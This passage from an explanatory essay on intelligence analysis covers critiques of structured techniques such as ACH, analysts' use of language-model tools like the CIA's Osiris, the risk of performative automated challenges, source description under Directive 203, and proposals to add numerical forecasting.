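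A third group thinks that both sides neglect knowledge of the subject. The analyst Peter Mattis argues in War on the Rocks' *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis* that general methods such as ACH do not teach anyone how a foreign political system works or what a report from inside it means. The krypton example supports him, because an analyst who knew nothing about oil pipelines could complete all eight of Heuer's steps and still report a secret nuclear programme. MacEachin's false premises often come from the same lack of knowledge. A method can expose such a premise, but a reader needs the right knowledge to question it.

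### Language models in the analyst's office

In 2024 the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA program based on a language model. Osiris summarized unclassified and commercially available material, with references, and answered follow-up questions. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences at North Carolina State University has held summer programmes on generating daily reports tailored to each analyst. Both uses involve reading and drafting, which take up much of an analyst's day.

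Using models to challenge an assessment is a more ambitious idea. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a US publication on national security, argues that AI tools can now test competing hypotheses "at scale", which used to take too much time and labour. The article also warns that the standards can become "performative", with analysts completing the required steps for the sake of the record. Automatic challenges could make that worse, because a model can add three plausible alternatives to any draft in seconds, which would satisfy a reviewer who checks only that alternatives are present.

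The challenge also needs to be independent. If the same model summarises the reports and then criticises the conclusion, any point it missed in the summary will also be missing from its criticism. An analyst can reduce this risk by giving the original reports, without the draft, to a different model or a colleague.

McMahon examines whether analysts who use AI can still meet Directive 203 and recommends amending it. The requirement to describe sources is an obvious difficulty. A summary that leaves out "the informant heard this from his cousin" makes second-hand evidence look first-hand, and every rating above it in the argument is then too high. The article in The Cipher Brief proposes that analysts record the data, prompts and choice of model behind each result, and adds that a recent directive on AI covers part of this. With such a record, a reviewer could repeat the summary and compare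 it with the original reports.

Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, propose a different addition. They want analysts to combine the existing techniques with forecasting methods, including numerical probabilities and precisely worded questions. A forecast with a date and a number, such as a 30% chance that a government falls by June, can be checked later against what happened. Agencies could then measure accuracy, which their present reviews leave out, whether a person or a model wrote the first draft.
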